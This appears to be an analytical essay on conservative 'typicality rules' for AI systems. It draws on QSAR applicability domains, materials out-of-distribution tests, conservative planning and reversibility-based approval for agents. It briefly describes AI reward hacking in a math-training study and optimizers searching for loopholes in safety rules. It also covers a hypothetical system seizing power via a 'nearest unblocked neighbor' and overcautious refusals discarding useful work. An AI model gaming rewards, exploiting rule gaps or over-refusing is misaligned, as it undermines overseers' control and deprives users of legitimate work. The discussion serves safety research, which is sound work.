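On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. Leslie Valiant made the conjecture in 1979, according to the December 3 edition of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

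The proofs concern two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more products. The determinant subtracts some of them, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can find the determinant quickly even for large tables, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

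*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the exact bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least about *n*<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup></sup> additions and multiplications, where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's bound has 1/4 in place of 1/3. Both exponents grow without limit as *n* increases, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that for more than 40 years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent higher than the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n*.

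The problem was familiar to complexity theorists, who had worked on it for 47 years, and the method was partly familiar too. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, describes both proofs as a highly nontrivial "compression" followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place, and mathematicians have used it since the 19th century. But *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program aimed directly at a version of this question. A system that kept to the approaches experts had been pursuing might have spent its time on that program.

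A typicality rule would therefore give different results depending on what it examined. The question and the diagonalization would pass, but the compression step probably wouldn't, and the finished proof resembles nothing that came before it. A longer proof would also be more likely to be flagged. Anthropic's proof comes with 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. If a rule had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging each line, independently of the others, a proof of that length would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing.

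Aaronson also describes a smaller result from the same day, again a new method for a decades-old problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The running time of the previous best method grew slightly faster than the size of the network. The new method takes linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it doesn't rely on random choices. The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, and say they then checked and simplified its work.

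Some people see such results as mere recombination, but most human mathematics also combines known ideas. A complexity theorist jokes about this in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), saying that AI is only combining known ideas, as opposed to most mathematicians, who come up with new ones. A typicality rule must either allow new combinations, and therefore a great deal that nobody has tried before, or block most research.

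### New proteins from familiar parts

Protein design shows how large the difference between parts and combinations can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes laboratory tests of proteins designed by a general-purpose model. GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialized biology models then supplied amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound their target, with at least one success for each of the five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reached 19% in its original paper.

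Little about the task was new. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) lists the targets as PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A, which were all known proteins with known structures. The candidates used the same small set of amino acids as other proteins. Only the order of these amino acids was new, but a chain of 60, with 20 kinds possible at each position, has about 10<sup>78</sup> possible sequences. A rule against unfamiliar inputs would block almost every design worth testing if it strictly compared whole sequences with past examples, but would allow almost every design if it compared only individual parts.

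The other 287 candidates failed, which is some evidence for caution. The failures did little harm here because a laboratory test caught each one before anyone relied on the protein.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists already apply a version of the typicality rule through the applicability domains of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a molecule's properties from its structure.

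In November 2004, member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five items of information that should accompany a model that regulators are asked to consider. The third item in OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory notes, these models simplify chemistry, so each can make reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

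The principle requires only a statement of the model's limits. Under a stricter, widely used definition, quoted in *Chemometric modeling of odor threshold property of diverse aroma components of wine*, a model should ideally make predictions only inside its domain, "by interpolation not extrapolation". Under later guidance from the OECD (2023), which covers individual predictions as well as models, assessors check whether the substance lies within the domain.

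Many modelers skip even the first step. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models that predict disruption of the thyroid hormone system, found no explicit domain for 32 of them (about 37%), which the reviewers call alarming. The finding suggests that a safeguard can be standard in a field for 20 years without everyone using it, although some of these models may have had an obvious domain that their developers didn't write down.

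Critics complain that applicability domains leave out nearly all of chemistry. *Mixture‐Quantitative Structure–Property Relationship Approaches for Jet Fuel‐Component Blends* cites an estimate that more than 10<sup>60</sup> molecules are possible with up to 30 carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur atoms. A database of a million compounds would contain at most one in 10<sup>54</sup> of these.

Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* supports the complaint with data on kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block. The company measures the distance between two molecules by the share of their structural fragments that only one of them has. A typical applicability domain might include only molecules within 0.4 or 0.6 of the nearest training compound. Variational AI measured how far random compounds tested on other kinds of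 protein were from the nearest compound tested on a given kinase. The vast majority were more than 0.6 away, even for a kinase with 77,552 tested compounds.

Predictions of potency became less accurate with distance from the training compounds. They were typically wrong by a factor of about three near those compounds, and by a factor of 10 and then about 26 farther away. Variational AI argues that predictions with even a 26-fold error can separate a potent compound from an inactive one, so abstaining there would discard useful predictions. The company sells drug-discovery AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that the acceptable error depends on what the prediction is for. A chemist choosing which 50 compounds to test can accept errors that would be dangerous in setting a dose.

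Its sample is less convincing as evidence about promising compounds. Random drug-like molecules mostly lie far from known kinase drugs, but chemists seldom pick their next compound at random. *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery* (von Korff and Sander, 2022) describes the usual course of a project, in which chemists start with a few modestly active molecules and keep modifying them. The next compound usually resembles the earlier ones, so it lies inside the applicability domain. The result they hope for, such as stronger binding than any compound has yet shown, lies outside it.

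Von Korff and Sander tested how well models predict values outside the range they were trained on. They randomly stripped atoms from three best-selling drugs to make nine sets of about 300 related molecules, then had models predict properties that can be calculated exactly from the structure, such as molecular weight. When they shuffled the molecules before dividing them into training and test sets, several methods predicted weight with a typical error of 1% or 2%. Errors were much larger when they sorted the molecules first, so that a model trained on one end of the range had to predict values beyond it. One popular method, the random forest, averages values from its training data, so it can't predict that a new molecule will be better than the best training example.

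The molecules in the sorted tests were closely related to the training molecules, so a typicality rule that checked only general structural similarity could have let many of them through even though the predictions were failing. In this kind of work, the rule may block less than its critics fear, but it may also miss failures that its supporters hope it would catch.

Real projects do drift, however. In *Modeling the Soil Dissipation Kinetics of Small Molecules*, Scholz, Marchese Robinson and colleagues (2026) used data from the agrochemical company Syngenta to train models that predict how quickly candidate pesticides disappear from soil. To test whether a new compound was in the domain, they averaged its distance to the five most similar training compounds. They excluded the compound if, based on the same averages for the training compounds, the chance of a distance that large was 5% or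 less.

The models were trained on 684 compounds and tested on 100 others chosen at random from the same period. Syngenta then tested them on 210 new compounds from studies over about the next 14 months, some of which fell in regions of chemical space not covered by the training compounds. On the *R*<sup>2</sup> scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best model scored 0.46 on the random test and 0.31 on the later compounds. Both scores depend on giving the model the first soil measurement. In little more than a year, the company's ordinary work had moved into less familiar chemistry, and the predictions became less accurate but still had some value.

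### When new chemistry is not really unfamiliar

The best evidence that a typicality rule would abstain needlessly comes from materials science. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests in which models predicted properties of kinds of material left out of their training data. Some tests left out every material containing a given element, while others left out a whole row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The tests used three databases, with about 76,000, 146,000 and a million entries, and models ranging from simple decision trees to neural networks.

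The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when a material forms from its elements. On the database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN achieved an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out an element, compared with 68% for a simpler method based on decision trees. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 in every test that left out a space group, which is a class of crystal symmetry. A system that stopped whenever it met a new element or symmetry would have discarded many excellent predictions.

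The models could do this because their inputs described elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. An element missing from the training data still had neighbors in that data. A language model in the same tests received each element as a separate word and did worst on most of the missing elements.

Prediction failed mainly for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, the predictions were worse than guessing the average (*R*<sup>2</sup> below zero). Li and colleagues attribute these failures to chemistry that differs sharply from that of the other elements. When they increased a training set without hydrogen compounds from 10,000 to a million materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold.

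Even some failed predictions were useful. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the formation energies of oxygen compounds, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. A model can score badly and still rank materials well. For example, if the true values are −1, −2 and −3 and the model predicts 0, −1 and −2, the ranking is perfect but *R*<sup>2</sup> is −0.5. A chemist using these predictions to find the most stable of the three materials would pick the right one, so abstaining would be unnecessary for that purpose.

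Li and colleagues then checked whether the test materials were unfamiliar to the models themselves. A trained model represents each material as a list of numbers. They reduced these lists to two dimensions and measured the density of training materials around each test material. They counted a test material as outside the familiar region if this density was below a set threshold.

| Materials left out of training | Share inside the familiar region | Accuracy |
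|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% | Much lower outside the region than overall |
| Containing oxygen | 13% | *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9 for some materials inside, close to 0 outside |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% | *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.8 inside |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% | Better than on ordinary test materials |
| Containing any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | Good |

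These figures weaken both the case for the typicality rule and the case against it. A rule based on labels, such as "contains an element not seen before", would stop all the materials in the table. A rule based on density would let the system act on more than nine in ten of those with five or more elements, and it would stop most of the oxygen compounds, where the predictions were poor. The objection that the rule causes needless abstention is therefore strongest against crude measures of similarity. Density is a better measure but still made mistakes, since some materials in dense areas had large prediction errors and some in sparse areas had small ones.

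Pixel-by-pixel comparison is another poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is. Variational AI found no relation between a standard image classifier's accuracy and an image's pixel-by-pixel distance from the nearest training image. Two photographs of Persian cats are about as far apart in pixels as photographs of a cat and an electric fan. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance predicts errors well, but that study compared images after a network had compressed them, which probably explains the difference.

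### Caution in the search for better designs

Engineering design demands more of a model than prediction does. An engineer may train a model on a fixed collection of past designs and their measured scores, then search for the design with the highest predicted score. The search will tend to pick designs that the model overrates, because it selects for high predictions whether or not they are accurate. The farther the search goes from past designs, the more room there is for such errors.

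Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). They train the model *f* to minimize

½ · E<sub>*D*</sub>[(*f*(*x*) − *y*)<sup>2</sup>] + α · (E<sub>μ</sub>[*f*(*x*)] − E<sub>*D*</sub>[*f*(*x*)]),

where *D* is the collection of past designs *x* with measured scores *y*, and μ stands for the designs that a search reaches when it starts from past designs and climbs toward higher predictions. The squared error makes the model fit the measured scores. The rest of the formula lowers the predictions for designs that the search reaches and raises them for past designs, and α sets how strongly. The final search starts from the best past design and climbs the predictions of this more pessimistic model.

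With α at zero, the search extrapolates unchecked. A very large α keeps it close to what engineers have already built. In between, the search can still choose a new design if its predicted advantage is large enough. Suppose the best past design scores 6 and an ordinary model predicts 10 for a new one. If the penalty for caution is 3, the search still prefers the new design, but if the penalty is 5, it stays with the old one. The typicality rule would reject the new design in both cases if it fell outside the threshold, however high its predicted score.

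Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues reported that their method outperformed several existing ones on tasks that included protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials. So moderate caution can produce better designs, because it stops the search from pursuing the model's mistakes. In such cases safety increases usefulness instead of reducing it, but only while the errors that caution prevents outnumber the improvements it blocks.

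Too much caution leads a system to produce near-copies of its training data. *t-SMILES*, a 2024 paper on generating molecules, relays the common criticism that generators trained to imitate known molecules produce output with a "striking similarity" to their training set. It proposes combining such a generator with methods that assemble molecules from fragments without training, so that the search can go beyond familiar molecules but keep some knowledge of them.

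OpenAI's protein tests suggest that a cautious search can succeed far more often but gives up entirely new proteins. In a second set of experiments, the company's models redesigned parts of antibodies that already worked. For six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences bound their targets, or 70%. For five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments kept their ability to bind, or 66%. Tests of entirely new binding proteins succeeded 35 times out of 322, or 10.9%. If OpenAI had spent those 322 tests on redesigns with a 70% success rate, it would have had about 225 successes, but all of them would have been variations on existing antibodies. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in more than familiarity.

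A better measure of familiarity may let researchers search farther from known molecules at the same risk. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2026) trains one model both to predict whether a molecule is active and to rebuild the molecule from a compressed description. Molecules that the model rebuilds badly count as unfamiliar. Across more than 30 datasets, this unfamiliarity score identified out-of-distribution molecules and predicted how reliable the activity predictions would be. The researchers used the score to choose compounds for laboratory tests on two kinases and found seven that were active at low micromolar concentrations, a reasonable starting strength for a drug project. All seven had limited similarity to the training molecules, so a strict rule based on structural similarity could have excluded them.

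### How much useful work stays in familiar territory

Most science and engineering tasks probably involve familiar inputs. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that is already known. This is one experienced mathematician's guess, but it fits drug discovery, where the next compound usually resembles the last, and the materials tests, where most supposedly new chemistry was close to the training data. This work counts as familiar only if the similarity measure ignores superficial differences and accepts new combinations of known parts.

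A typicality rule may sacrifice less usefulness on the hardest problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, thinks that P versus NP will need new techniques that AI won't find on its own, though he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. If he is right about P versus NP, the rule would sacrifice little there for now, because the system couldn't have solved the problem anyway. The loss would appear once systems could invent such techniques.

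The share of tasks a rule blocks can be very different from the share of value it blocks. Suppose 90 out of 100 projects are familiar and worth 1 unit each, and the other 10 are unfamiliar. Blocking the unfamiliar projects loses 10% of the total value if they are also worth 1 unit each, half if they are worth 9 units each, and about 92% if they are worth 100 units each.

Unfamiliar projects also fail more often, which reduces the loss from refusing them. With success rates like those in OpenAI's protein experiments, about 70% for familiar work and 11% for unfamiliar work, an unfamiliar success would have to be worth roughly 58 times as much as a familiar one before the rule lost half the value. The first treatment for an untreatable disease could easily be worth that much more than a slightly better version of an existing drug. A fragrance with an unusual ring structure almost certainly isn't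 worth 58 ordinary ones, so a fragrance company could accept a strict rule that would be far too damaging for a laboratory looking for new medicines.

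## Limiting the rule to goals, plans or irreversible actions

A research laboratory can lose most of the value of an AI system's work if a typicality rule covers everything the system does. Developers could instead apply the rule to only one part of that work, and the loss depends heavily on which part they choose. For the AI chemist, they have four main options.

| The rule applies to | What it blocks | What it lets through |
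|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A product unlike the known ones | An ordinary product made by a bizarre method |
| The steps of a plan | A catalyst nobody has tried | A new product made by standard reactions |
| Thoughts and hypotheses | Considering a strange structure at all | Ideas close to the existing literature |
| Actions in the world | Making or releasing an unfamiliar compound | Any idea or calculation |

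### What counts as success

The narrow concept in the burrito problem applies the rule to the goal. The system may produce only things that closely resemble its examples of success, but it can choose how to produce them. A drug laboratory could define the concept by effects instead of structure, so that a new painkiller would have to resemble existing ones only in relieving pain and sparing the liver. Its chemists would then have to think of every effect that matters, which is the kind of work narrow concepts are supposed to make unnecessary.

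The concept also has to describe the object itself, not how it appears to the system. Yudkowsky points out in his Arbital entry that two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisonous, so the system needs a narrow concept of burritos, not of burrito pictures. Similarly, the chemist's concept has to describe the compound in the flask, not the instrument's reading, because a faulty instrument can give a familiar reading for an unfamiliar compound.

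A narrow goal also does not restrict the method. A system could make an ordinary burrito with newly invented nanomachines, which could be far more dangerous than the goal itself.

### Conservative planning

Yudkowsky's answer to this is conservative planning, which applies the rule to the steps of a plan. A conservative planner would buy the ingredients and cook them. In another of his examples, a system inside a video game has seen human players run around and must move a box across a room. It can fly, but a conservative plan stays on the ground. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* counts a plan as conservative if it resembles plans that people approved earlier, or chains of events that already happen in the world. Approved plans are the safer standard, because the events that already happen include harmful ones such as poisonings.

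The proposal has two versions. In one, the system looks for a plan with few or no unusual steps. In the other, it looks for the best plan and flags any unusual steps for a person to check before it acts.

Suppose the AI chemist knows two ways to make a compound. One takes 12 standard reactions, and the other takes five, including one with an untried catalyst. If each reaction keeps 90% of the material, the long route yields 28% of the theoretical maximum and the short route 59%. An AI that avoids unusual steps would take the long route and make less than half as much of the compound. If it flags unusual steps instead, it can submit the short route with the catalyst step marked, and still use the long route if the person says no.

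The choice between avoiding unusual steps and flagging them for a person to check matters more when every route has an unusual step. Yudkowsky describes avoiding unusual steps as a preference, other things being equal, so the system could take the least unusual route without anyone checking it. If developers turned the preference into a ban, the system would produce nothing. Flagging avoids both outcomes only if the person can recognize a dangerous step, and Yudkowsky concedes that it has the standard problems of user checking.

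An AI system should also raise concerns before it starts work. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave uses the comparison of a surgeon, who should turn down a worrying operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through. An AI system that pauses for advice while a chemical reaction is heating up may cause more harm than if it had finished or never started.

Yudkowsky intends conservative planning partly as a backup for other safeguards. If developers limit a system's side effects but the limit has a loophole, the system might plan to turn all matter within reach into pink-painted cars. A conservative planner wouldn't automatically take stars apart for more material, because that step is so unusual. A rule that only has to block steps like that can have a very loose threshold. It would probably allow the untried catalyst, but it would also allow many actions that cause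 ordinary chemical accidents.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Checking steps one at a time is attractive because whole plans are almost always new. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, illustrates this in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* with the example of putting on a sock. Nobody has put on this sock in this place with this song stuck in their head, but the hand movements and the stretch of the fabric are familiar. In his picture of the brain, people store a prediction of how rewarding each part will be and must combine these predictions to judge the whole plan.

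Byrnes describes a range of ways for an AI system to combine its ratings of a plan's parts. The most cautious system rates a plan by its worst part, so one bad part is enough to reject it. This system also needs a default of doing nothing, which must always be acceptable, in case every plan has a bad part. A system in the middle of the range uses the mean rating, and the most aggressive system rates a plan by its best part.

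Suppose the AI chemist scores each part from −10 to 10, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Plan | Product | Reaction | Waste | Purification | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of a known painkiller | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Promising new painkiller, foul-smelling waste | 9 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
| Even more promising one, explosive reaction | 10 | −8 | 1 | 1 | −8 | 1 | 10 |

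If the foul-smelling plan is the only one available, a chemist using the mean or the maximum approves it, but a chemist using the minimum rejects a promising medicine because of a bad smell. If all three plans are available, the chemist picks the known painkiller using the minimum, the foul-smelling plan using the mean and the explosive one using the maximum.

Developers could make the veto less strict. If a part had to score below −2 to block a plan, the explosion would still block it but the smell wouldn't. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to set such a threshold, since a system that is too strict can do nothing and one that is too lax misses important problems. Long plans make the threshold harder to set, because each extra part could trigger a veto.

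A reader of Byrnes's post suggested a similar veto for objectives, in which the system acts only when an action is neutral or better on every objective. This approach depends on choosing the objectives carefully. If one objective were saving electricity, the veto would block nearly all laboratory work.

The mean is less restrictive than the minimum but easier to game, because harmless parts can offset a harmful one. If the chemist added five parts scoring 5 each to the explosive plan, its mean would rise from 1 to 3.2 and it would rank above the other two, even though its minimum would stay at −8.

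Something similar happened when Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models on mathematics problems using a score for each reasoning step. The usual method adds up the scores of later steps, which lets a few high-scoring steps make up for wrong ones, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The models learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. When the researchers used the minimum of the scores instead, the models did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, with 30% as many training steps. The scores measured whether a step was correct, not whether it was dangerous, so the experiment mainly shows that a minimum is harder to game than a sum.

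Byrnes's rules also depend on how good each part is, not how familiar it is, and a part that nobody has tried has no stored judgment. If developers treat it as neutral, the untried catalyst passes without a check. If they treat it as bad, a veto amounts to applying the typicality rule to every part. No way of combining the parts' scores will catch a danger that arises only when the parts are used together. Bleach and ammonia are both familiar, useful cleaners, but together they give off toxic gas. If each scores above zero, the minimum, mean and maximum are also above zero, so a rule based on any of them would allow using both.

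Byrnes also suggests pausing the system when a plan combines a very good part with a very bad one. People would then look at the thoughts behind each part and teach the system which they prefer. This would catch the explosive plan without pausing the other two, though it would miss the cleaners. Byrnes calls the whole proposal vague and a small piece of an incomplete story.

### Free thought and cautious action

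Applying the rule to thoughts would reduce usefulness the most, because the AI chemist could never find out whether an unfamiliar structure was any good. Even mild caution can have this effect. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), agents tuned for caution can drift toward safe, well-known ideas, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong.

The alternative is to let the system think freely and be cautious only about what it does. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give a reason for this in *Revisable by Design*. Developers can always erase an agent's recent thoughts and return it to an earlier point, but they can only partly undo its effects on the world. Reading a file changes nothing, and an agent can undo creating a file by deleting it. It can't unsend an email, though it can send a correction. If it deletes the only copy of some data, even a more capable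 agent couldn't recover it, so the caution has to come before the action.

Anthropic's document similarly says that a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion, and that acting on the conclusion may matter far more than exploring it. In novel or unclear situations, Anthropic wants Claude to accept a worse expected outcome to reduce variance, and sums this up as "If in doubt, don't". It also says that overcautious refusals have serious downsides.

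In an essay on how human-like the motivations of safe AI need to be, Joe Carlsmith argues that rules about actions also tolerate more error than goals do. A very powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe. A system that rejects any action that involves lying can be safe even if its goals are somewhat wrong. It would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later, so it has no reason to seize control of the future to reduce the number of lies.

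A rule on irreversible actions blocks much less than a rule on unfamiliar inputs. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools that AI agents can use. By its draft labels, 62.1% of the tools have no effect on the outside world, 5.8% have effects that the agent can fully reverse, and 21.5% have strictly irreversible effects. An agent that needed approval for all tools outside the first two groups could still use about 68% of them freely.

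They also replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different rules would have required approval. Their reversibility rule would have required it 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, and let 78% of the agent's actions through. A cruder rule that required approval for every action that changes anything would have done so 1,895 times. So on these tasks, the reversibility rule let most actions through because it exempted reading, and sorting changes by reversibility saved no interruptions.

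Under a rule that stopped only high-severity actions, the agent would have asked for approval 1,087 times. In a separate set of runs in which attackers tried to take over the agent, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29. The high-severity rule would have stopped nine of these actions, the crude rule 18 and their own rule all 29. Their rule would have stopped the last 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak of private data. An AI chemist that looks up an unusual compound online may reveal what its employer is working on, so even research that seems to involve only thinking can have effects outside the laboratory. Ideas can also do harm once other people have them, and publishing one, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, is irreversible.

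People may also disagree about what is reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, his rating matched the draft for only 75 and was more cautious for 67. Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests where someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other person's work every time.

Developers could narrow the rule further by having the system stop only before actions that are both unfamiliar and irreversible. If one action in ten is unfamiliar and one in five is irreversible, and the two are independent, the system would stop four times in a 200-step plan instead of 20. In research, unfamiliar actions are probably more likely than others to be irreversible. For example, nobody knows how to clean up a compound that has never been made before. If every unfamiliar action were irreversible, the system would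 stop 20 times again.

### Tests between an idea and its consequences

Letting an AI system reason freely is safe only if something catches bad ideas before anyone acts on them. This protection is strongest in mathematics, where a system can write a proof by any method and have Lean check it, as happened with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A mistake in the reasoning then wastes only computing time.

Experiments can give similar protection. Google DeepMind describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and an AI agent called Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. The agent was free to suggest anything, and its one failure harmed no patients because the drugs were tested on cells.

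However, tests like these are scarce. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

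Automation will help the AI chemist sooner than most. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Even in a fully automated laboratory, cells take time to grow.

The shortage of tests weakens the argument for free thought in one respect. If a laboratory can test 50 compounds a week and its AI chemist proposes 1,000, a rule that removed the 300 least familiar would still leave 700, far more than the laboratory could test. The loss would depend on how many of the best 50 were among the 300 removed, which could be several in drug discovery and almost none in routine work.

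Some effects also can't be tested in advance. Hall notes that simulating larger and more complex experiments takes more complex models, and that the data to train them is hard to get. A six-month trial will not reveal harm that takes 20 years to appear, and a laboratory test may miss harm to an ecosystem.

A design can also pass every test and still be dangerous. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because, unlike the alternatives, they were neither toxic nor flammable. Researchers didn't realize until the 1970s that these gases destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A rule against releasing unfamiliar compounds would have stopped the first factory, but if the rule had only required a person to review the release, that person would almost certainly have approved it.

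Automatic checkers miss similar problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a program compared the models' final answers with the correct ones. Some long, highly repetitive responses passed this check, and training on them ruined the models within five updates.

### Harmful cases inside the rule

A powerful search makes such gaps more dangerous, because it can find them. Suppose an AI chemist considers 10,000 compounds, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 99% of the dangerous ones. About 10 dangerous compounds pass, along with 9,000 safe ones. A random compound that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. But the AI picks the one with the highest predicted performance. If whatever makes those 10 compounds dangerous also makes them perform well, it may pick one of them every time.

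Yudkowsky gives the same warning about the typicality rule itself. If developers rely on the rule to control a very powerful optimizer, it must have no loopholes, because the optimizer will in effect search for them. He thinks the idea of staying close to familiar cases might be simple enough to have none. But even a narrow concept could include dangerous cases, and a strong search for the best permitted option could select one.

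Carlsmith discusses a related worry about rules on actions, called the "nearest unblocked neighbor". A system trained not to lie may find a way to seize power without lying, and if developers forbid more actions, it may just find another they haven't forbidden. He thinks the concern is real, but most serious when a system has a great many ways to seize power. If its environment allows only a few, a rule that blocks those may be enough.

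Yudkowsky suggests two ways to make the rule more robust. One is to flag unusual steps and results for a person instead of having the system search automatically for a plan that passes, because that search finds the loopholes. The other is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only permitted one with some special property the system is looking for. If one compound among 9,000 permitted ones scored far above the rest, the chemist would have to treat that score as a warning. A great discovery would look the same, so this would flag some of the chemist's best work. Yudkowsky also sees a logical difficulty in that anything the system plans is already special because the system planned it.

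## Deferring only when plausible interpretations disagree

Under ambiguity-based deferral, a system defers only when the hypotheses that fit its training data give different answers, because the data then can't determine which is right.

### A parable about tanks

Taylor and colleagues explain the problem with an old parable. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. All the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. This may not have happened, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles,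 which varied with the day the slides were made.

Two hypotheses fit the tank photographs, one based on the type of tank and one based on brightness. They disagree about a bright photograph of an American tank, so a system that kept both would defer on it. Once a person labeled the picture, the system would discard the brightness hypothesis and need no help with the next American tank in the sun or Soviet tank under clouds. A system that deferred only on atypical pictures could easily fail to defer on this one, because it has seen plenty of American tanks and sunny scenes. It might also defer on a Soviet tank in bright sun seen from an odd angle, even though both hypotheses label that picture correctly.

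The system has to notice that there are two different ideas, which is harder than finding the exact boundary of one. If all its hypotheses were about brightness, it might show people gray rectangles and ask which ones were tanks. The answers would refine its idea of "sunny" without helping it learn anything about tanks.

Values can be ambiguous in the same way. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests whether language models learn people's fundamental values or only their surface-level preferences. For example, if a user always picks answers that are both honest and formal, those choices fit a concern for honesty and a taste for formality equally well.

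### Knows What It Knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned the idea into a formal model of learning, which they called KWIK after the title. The system starts with a set of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is correct. An adversary may choose the inputs. When the set is finite and the answers contain no noise, the system does the following for each input:

1. It works out the answer that each remaining hypothesis gives.
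2. If they all agree, it gives that answer.
3. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and receives the correct answer.
4. It discards every hypothesis that gave a different answer.

The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, so whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, their shared answer is right. Each deferral eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so with *N* hypotheses the system defers at most *N* − 1 times and never makes a mistake.

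Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One customer starts a fight on every visit unless another customer, the peacemaker, is also there. The system knows who is in the bar each night and has to predict whether there will be a fight. With 30 customers there are about 1.07 billion possible groups, and a system that trusted only groups it had seen before might have to defer on every one. But there are only 870 ways to pick a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so a KWIK system defers at most 869 times. After that it can predict the outcome for hundreds of millions of groups it has never seen.

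Noise makes learning much more expensive. Suppose the system has to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, to within ε and with a chance of failure of at most δ. It sees one toss each time it defers, and the bound on its deferrals is

ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>).

For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, this comes to about 1,060 deferrals, all spent on one coin.

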